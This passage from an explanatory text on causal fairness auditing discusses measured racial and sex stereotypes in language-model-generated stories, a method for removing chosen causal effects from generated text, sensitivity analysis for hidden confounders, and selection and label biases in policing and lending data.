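The direct effect kept its sign when Gemma received people's real education and income, and reversed only when Gemma supplied those details too. This can happen because a direct effect may vary with the mediators, just as the lender's bonus could be larger for applicants with secure jobs. An auditor who gave the model complete profiles and asked only about marijuana would have missed the reversal.

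Plečko concludes that Gemma holds a stereotype that contradicts the data. The shift of 8.1 points from the survey to the second stage is well outside the margins of error, so Gemma clearly departs from the survey. But when Gemma generated everything, the margin was so wide that the effect could have had either sign, so the experiment does not establish that the stereotype appears in stories Gemma writes from scratch.

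The second case is Qwen 3.5 27B on diabetes. Replacing only the outcome mechanism cut the direct effect of minority status from 5.7 points to 0.2. When the model supplied everything, the direct effect was −1.8 and the indirect effect was −6.3, so its stories gave white people the higher risk along both paths. Such a reversal is not necessarily an improvement, because a clinic that relied on such a model to decide whom to screen could overlook minority patients at real risk.

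All of these results depend on how well Llama 3.3 70B read the stories. In a check of 140 answers, 4.9% of the stories were too unclear for a person to judge, and Llama agreed with the person on 96.4% of the rest. The 3.6% error rate is close in size to some of the effects. Errors equally common in both groups would mostly shrink an effect, but errors concentrated in one group could create a false one. The check covered only stories from the drug-use survey, with no separate agreement figures by race. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the ten models under test.

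The analysis also needs a person to specify the causal graph, and it does not cover a model that infers causes from their effects, such as by guessing someone's sex from their salary. Plečko left out closed models because of the cost. Several of the ten models tested are well behind current ones, so the percentages describe those ten better than they describe language models in general.

### Generating text with chosen effects removed

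In October 2026, Okanović and colleagues presented Causally Fair Generation, a five-step method for removing such effects from generated text.

1. A language model lists the variables that a request supplies and those it asks for.
2. A statistical model learns from survey data how these variables occur together in the population.
3. The program takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
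4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which paths to permit, and the program rewrites the survey data to match.
5. The program draws a record from the rewritten data, and the language model turns it into a story.

The rewriting preserves people's ranks. If a woman earns more than 70% of comparable women, the program gives her a salary higher than that of 70% of comparable men. Okanović and colleagues prove that when the user removes every effect of the attribute, the generated details follow the same distribution for both groups, given the same background. If asked to guess a person's sex from their age and salary, the method draws the answer from the rewritten data, in which salary gives no information about sex once age is known.

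They tested four open-weight models on the same three surveys and on an artificial population whose true effects they knew. The table shows the average absolute effect on the final outcomes when they removed all three parts.

| | Before removal, percentage points | After removal, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Direct effect | 6.82 | 0.40 |
| Indirect effect | 2.62 | 0.20 |
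| Spurious part | 2.98 | 0.07 |

All three parts are small, so cancellation between them does not explain why the raw gap closed. Another test, on the artificial population, allowed paths from sex to salary through education and removed the rest. The average gap fell from 9.27 points to 4.15, and some gap should remain if education accounts for part of it.

The four models gave very similar results, as expected, since the program chooses the facts and the language model only writes them up. Results were much worse when the language model chose the facts. In a test that removed no effects, Okanović and colleagues compared the gaps in the stories with those in the population. Llama 3-8B's average error on the final outcomes was 0.63 points with their method, 4.14 with an ordinary prompt, and 12.42 with a prompt that included the correct percentages.

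The method requires survey data on the relevant population and a credible causal graph. For the three surveys, the researchers used the same graphs to remove the effects and to check that the effects were gone, so the check cannot reveal mistakes in the graphs. The artificial population provides a more independent test. The researchers generated the stories only once for each setting, so the margins of error do not cover variation between runs. As in Plečko's study, one of the models under test also read the stories, but here at least 98.7% of its answers matched the facts the program had chosen.

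The method cannot undo an effect already in the user's request unless the program overwrites what the user wrote. If a user supplies a real woman's education and asks for a salary, for example, any effect of sex on her education remains. The method also controls only the variables in the graph. Okanović and colleagues removed every effect of sex on salary from one sample story, in which a woman named Martha spends her afternoons gardening and works part-time as a library assistant. The program chose her sex, age, education, employment status and salary, but the language model added the gardening and the library work.

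## Testing the result against hidden causes and selective data

The auditor's estimate of 0.05 for the lender's direct effect assumes that, among applicants with the same region and job status, no unrecorded factor both affects approval and differs between the groups. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that observational data cannot verify this kind of assumption. But an auditor can use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the result.

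### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Suppose the records omit savings, and savings raise everyone's chance of approval by the same amount. Among applicants with the same region and job status, the error in the estimated direct effect is

error = (effect of savings on approval) × (share with savings in group 1 − share with savings in group 0).

If savings raise the chance of approval by 0.25 and are 20 points more common in group 1, the error is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. That accounts for the whole direct effect, so the lender may be ignoring ethnic group altogether. A factor that raises the chance of approval by 0.10 would have to be 50 points more common in group 1 to produce the same error.

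The recorded variables help show whether such a factor is plausible. A secure job raises approval by 0.40 and is 20 points more common in group 1, for a product of 0.08. Savings would need a product only five-eighths as large, or 0.05, to account for the whole effect, and a lender's file could easily omit a factor that strong. Even a bias of 0.03 would make the result uncertain, because with a margin of error of 0.02 the interval would then reach zero.

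Hidden causes can also conceal discrimination. In the earlier example, the unrecorded credit history raised the probability of approval by 0.40. Among comparable applicants, it was 10 percentage points less common in group 1, which hid 0.04 of the real bonus the lender gave that group.

If ethnic group affects savings, the 0.05 is still an effect of group, but it is not evidence that the lender responds to group.

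An analyst can test a result against a hidden cause by raising the cause's assumed strength until the effect disappears, then asking an expert whether a cause that strong is believable. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this reasoning to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes this approach from limiting the strength in advance and reporting the range of possible effects.

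### Reporting bounds

If the auditor is confident that no hidden factor changes approval by more than 0.25 or differs between the groups by more than 10 points, the error is at most 0.025. The direct effect then lies between 0.025 and 0.075.

Many methods replace the two limits with a single number, Γ. In a common version with two groups, any hidden trait, or its absence, may be at most Γ times as common in one group as in the other among people with the same recorded details. When Γ is 1, there are no hidden differences and the effect is a single figure. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) explains that raising Γ widens the range of possible effects. For the lender, the range for the direct effect reaches zero when Γ is only about 1.2. This is a severe test because Γ limits how unevenly the trait is spread but not how much it affects approval, so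 in the worst case the trait almost determines who gets a loan.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derived bounds of this kind for the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap, and trained models to keep the worst case small. On artificial data with a hidden cause, the direct effect lay between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model, between 0.05 and 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes, and between 0.00 and 0.01 for their own model. The second model's figures varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so its disadvantage is less certain than it appears from the averages. All three kinds of hidden cause they consider involve the sensitive attribute, which excludes the unrecorded credit history because it affects only jobs and approval.

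They also predicted prison sentences for US drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true hidden causes in those data, so this result can't show whether the method removed the right amount of the difference.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example of how to report a sensitivity analysis. The estimated direct effect of sex is 0.204, and its lower bound stays at or above 0.172 as the strength of the hidden cause rises from 0 to 1.5, far above the compliance threshold of 0.05. To judge this result, a reader needs to know what a strength of 1.5 means in practice, such as whether a hidden cause as important as education would exceed it.

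Some methods set no limit on the strength of hidden causes and rely on the causal graph alone. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies such a method to high COMPAS risk scores. It samples many possible patterns of hidden causes that fit the data and reports 95% intervals. The table shows how much each part contributes to the raw gap.

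| Comparison | Raw gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus all others | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −0.202 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
| Men minus women | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

The interval for race is narrow because of the graph, so the result is weaker than it looks. Rho and colleagues used FCI and background knowledge to draw a graph with no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious part must equal the raw gap. However, all three algorithms that Maasch and colleagues ran on COMPAS drew a direct arrow from race to the score. The wide intervals for age and sex better reflect how little the data establish once hidden causes are possible.

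Kilbertus and colleagues tested models that aim for counterfactual fairness. One predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, after removing the estimated influence of race. If an unrecorded factor, such as good teaching, raises both earlier grades and test scores, the model misjudges how those grades and scores would change with race. The researchers varied the strength of the correlation caused by such hidden factors and calculated how much predictions would change if a student's race were different.

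Unfairness rose sharply up to a correlation of about 0.1, slowly from there to about 0.9, and then sharply again. The researchers suspect that a poorly fitting model caused the first jump and numerical problems caused the last. The fair model still scored better than two ordinary models at every correlation, and also on survey data from staff of the UK's National Health Service. However, the researchers measured the ordinary models' unfairness as the distance from the fair model's predictions, which favours the fair model.

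### What refutation checks can detect

Causal software often includes refutation checks, which repeat an analysis after a change whose result the analyst can predict. Suppose the lender's records omit region, so the estimated total effect of group is 0.21 instead of 0.13. The analyst tries four checks.

| Check | Result with region missing | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random background variable | Still about 0.21: passes | A coding error or an unstable estimator |
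| Replace group with random labels (a placebo attribute) | About 0: passes | A method that finds effects in noise |
| Repeat on random subsets of the data | About 0.21 each time: passes | Dependence on a few influential records |
| Use an outcome that group cannot affect (a negative control) | 0.16 instead of 0: fails | A hidden cause |

The first three checks pass even though the estimate is wrong by 0.08. A random variable has no connection to group or approval, so adjusting for it should barely change the estimate, whether or not there are real hidden causes. Random group labels break group's links to both region and approval, so they can't reveal that region was responsible. Every random subset contains the same confounding as the full data.

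Subsets chosen for a reason, such as individual branches, are more useful. If the effect appears at one branch but not another, the auditor can check whether their staff or applicants differ.

The negative control in the table is fast broadband at the applicant's address, which depends on region but not on ethnic group. If 90% of applicants in prosperous regions have it and 50% in poorer ones, the rates are 82% in group 1 and 66% in group 0. An analysis that omits region would attribute this 16-point difference to ethnic group. That cannot be right, so the analyst knows that something is missing. The difference is not an estimate of the error for approvals, because region affects approvals and broadband by different amounts.

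A negative control can reveal a hidden cause only if that cause also affects the control. Broadband, for example, would not reveal bias from leaving credit history out of the analysis. Comparing daytime and nighttime traffic stops follows similar logic, with the nighttime stops as the control.

### When the records cover only some people

Police files cover people whom officers stopped, and a bank's repayment data cover people who got loans. If the sensitive attribute affects who enters the records, the people in them may not be comparable. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is true of most fairness datasets.

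In a hypothetical example, officers see 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians. In each group, 200 behave threateningly, and officers stop all of them. Officers also stop half of the other minority civilians but only an eighth of the other white civilians. Among both the threatening and the non-threatening civilians they stop, officers use force more often against minority civilians than white civilians.

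| | Minority | White |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening: stopped | 200 | 200 |
| Threatening: force used | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| Not threatening: stopped | 400 | 100 |
| Not threatening: force used | 60 (15%) | 10 (10%) |
| Force per stop | 30% | 37% |
| Force per civilian seen | 18% | 11% |

The police records show less force per stop against minority civilians, although officers treat them worse at every stage. Being stopped is a collider, because both race and behaviour affect it. Two-thirds of the white people in the records had behaved threateningly, compared with one-third of the minority people.

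If the records describe behaviour, an analyst can compare stops in which civilians behaved the same way and find the differences of 10 and 5 percentage points in the use of force. Across the 600 minority stops, those differences account for 40 uses of force. But race accounts for 70, since officers used force 180 times against minority civilians and 110 times against an equal number of white civilians who behaved in the same ways. The other 30 come from stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white.

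### The dispute over police records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, made this argument about a study of New York police by the economist Roland Fryer. They define the effect of race by asking what would have happened if a civilian of another race had been in the same encounter, at the same place and time, and had behaved the same way. This definition leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to Black neighbourhoods.

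Their correction requires an estimate of the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the example above, this share is half. They took their estimate from earlier research because the police files do not include people whom officers saw but did not stop.

| New York, 2003–2013 | Ignoring bias in stops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of racial bias | 10,000 | About 56,000 |
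| Share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory | 10% | 39% |

The corrected figures depend on the accuracy of the estimated share of biased stops. *Corrigendum*, by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, revisits the values they had used for this share, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The direction of the correction is more certain, provided that officers do stop minority civilians on weaker grounds.

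Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend studies of people already in the records when the question is about a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone the police have arrested. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. An analyst can therefore estimate how the prosecutor's perception of race affects charging decisions among arrested people, even if the arrests were biased.

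The estimate requires what they call subset ignorability:

Y(a) is independent of A, given X and M = 1, for each value a.

Here, A is race as the prosecutor perceives it, Y(a) is the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives race a, X is the recorded detail of the case, and M = 1 means that police made an arrest. Arrested people with the same recorded details must be equally likely to face charges if prosecutors perceive them all as the same race, whichever race that is. The condition fails if prosecutors also read witness statements that the analyst lacks and that are more common in cases with white suspects. Gaebler and colleagues applied the approach to about 20,000 felony arrests in one large US county.

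Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that studies relying on this condition can still severely underestimate discrimination. A note on the exchange, *bias both ways*, says they dismissed the condition as a "knife edge". The note adds that when data depart from the condition in the other direction, studies can overestimate one type of discrimination.

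Part of the disagreement arises because studies estimate different effects. The condition is believable for a prosecutor who sees only a written report that the analyst can also read. It is much less believable for police use of force on the street, where an officer reacts to gestures and tone of voice that no form records. Even when the condition holds, the analyst can estimate only the effect of race after the stop. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) shows that this effect cannot be used in place of the effect on everyone the police encounter.

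The note recommends the causal risk ratio, which compares the risk of force under the two races. In the example, it is 18% divided by 11%, or 1.64. An analyst can also calculate it by multiplying the ratio of force per stop (0.82) by the ratio of stop rates (2), without knowing how many people officers saw in total. The police records give the first ratio, but the second has to come from another source. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses data on people's movements and a sensitivity analysis for the assumptions that remain uncertain. More research of this kind would help more than further adjustment of the stop records.

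### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Data on reoffending usually record new arrests or convictions, which miss anyone the police do not catch. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of the others. Police catch 75% of reoffenders in one group and 90% in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them.

| | Less policed group | More policed group | Truth for both |
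|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 30% | 36% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 23% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 53% | 63% | 70% |

The more policed group appears to reoffend more, and a model trained on these records will tend to give its members higher scores. But the less policed group appears to have more false positives, because more of its flagged reoffenders are never caught and so are counted as wrongly flagged. If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, better records would widen the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

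These directions depend on how the errors arise. Fawkes and colleagues show that if all the errors are false convictions and don't depend on the score, the false positive rate is correct but the false negative rate may be wrong. If officials watch people with high scores more closely, the recorded false negative rate is too low.

An institution can also cause the outcome it later uses to judge people. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that sets interest rates separately from its approval model. If the bank charges one group higher rates, that group may default more often, and the defaults then seem to justify refusing loans to its members. Of the 12 benchmark datasets they linked to a real decision, all had a problem with labels, selection or a policy like this, and eight had all three.

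They then trained models to meet various fairness criteria on 14 datasets and calculated the worst gap that small data errors could hide. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to these errors, as expected, because it doesn't use the recorded outcome. Criteria based on whether positive or negative predictions prove correct were the most sensitive. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, the worst-case gap reached its maximum when up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were allowed.

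Small errors can do this because they may all fall in the same small set of records. If a group makes up 10% of the records and a fifth of its members have a favourable outcome, those people are 2% of the data, so errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them. Real errors are rarely so concentrated, so the worst case is consistent with the data but unlikely.

### When the attribute or another variable is wrong

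Random mistakes in the sensitive attribute make gaps look smaller. If the lender's files list 10% of each group under the other, the raw gap falls from 0.21 to 0.168. The reduction is greater for small groups. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, a 5% error rate shrinks the measured gap by about a third, because many of the people listed as members belong to the larger group.

Inferred attributes can have the opposite effect. Suppose the lender does not record ethnicity, and an auditor assumes that everyone in a prosperous region belongs to group 1. The approval rates are 68.7% in prosperous regions and 43.3% in poorer ones, so the estimated gap is 0.254 instead of 0.21. The auditor has attributed the effect of region to ethnicity, and cannot adjust for region because each inferred group lives in only one kind of region.

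Errors in other variables also bias the estimates. If the records misstate region at random, adjusting for it removes only some of the confounding, and the estimated total effect lies between 0.13 and 0.21. Random mistakes in 10% of job records raise the estimated direct effect from 0.05 to about 0.07 among applicants with a recorded secure job and 0.09 among the rest. These mistakes make part of the effect through jobs look like direct discrimination, so poor record-keeping could lead an auditor to accuse a lender of more direct discrimination than occurred.

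### A checklist for published claims

- Does the claim name the outcome, the groups and the change in the attribute that it has in mind?
- Which arrows are assumptions, and does the sign of the effect survive other defensible graphs?
- How strong would a hidden cause have to be to remove the effect, compared with the strongest recorded variable?
- Could the refutation checks have failed if an important cause were missing?
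- Did the attribute affect who entered the data?
- Who or what produced the outcome labels, and in which direction would their errors push the result?
- Did people report the attribute themselves, did someone else perceive it, or did an analyst infer it?
- If the claim ranks attributes, does it give an uncertainty interval for the difference between their effects?
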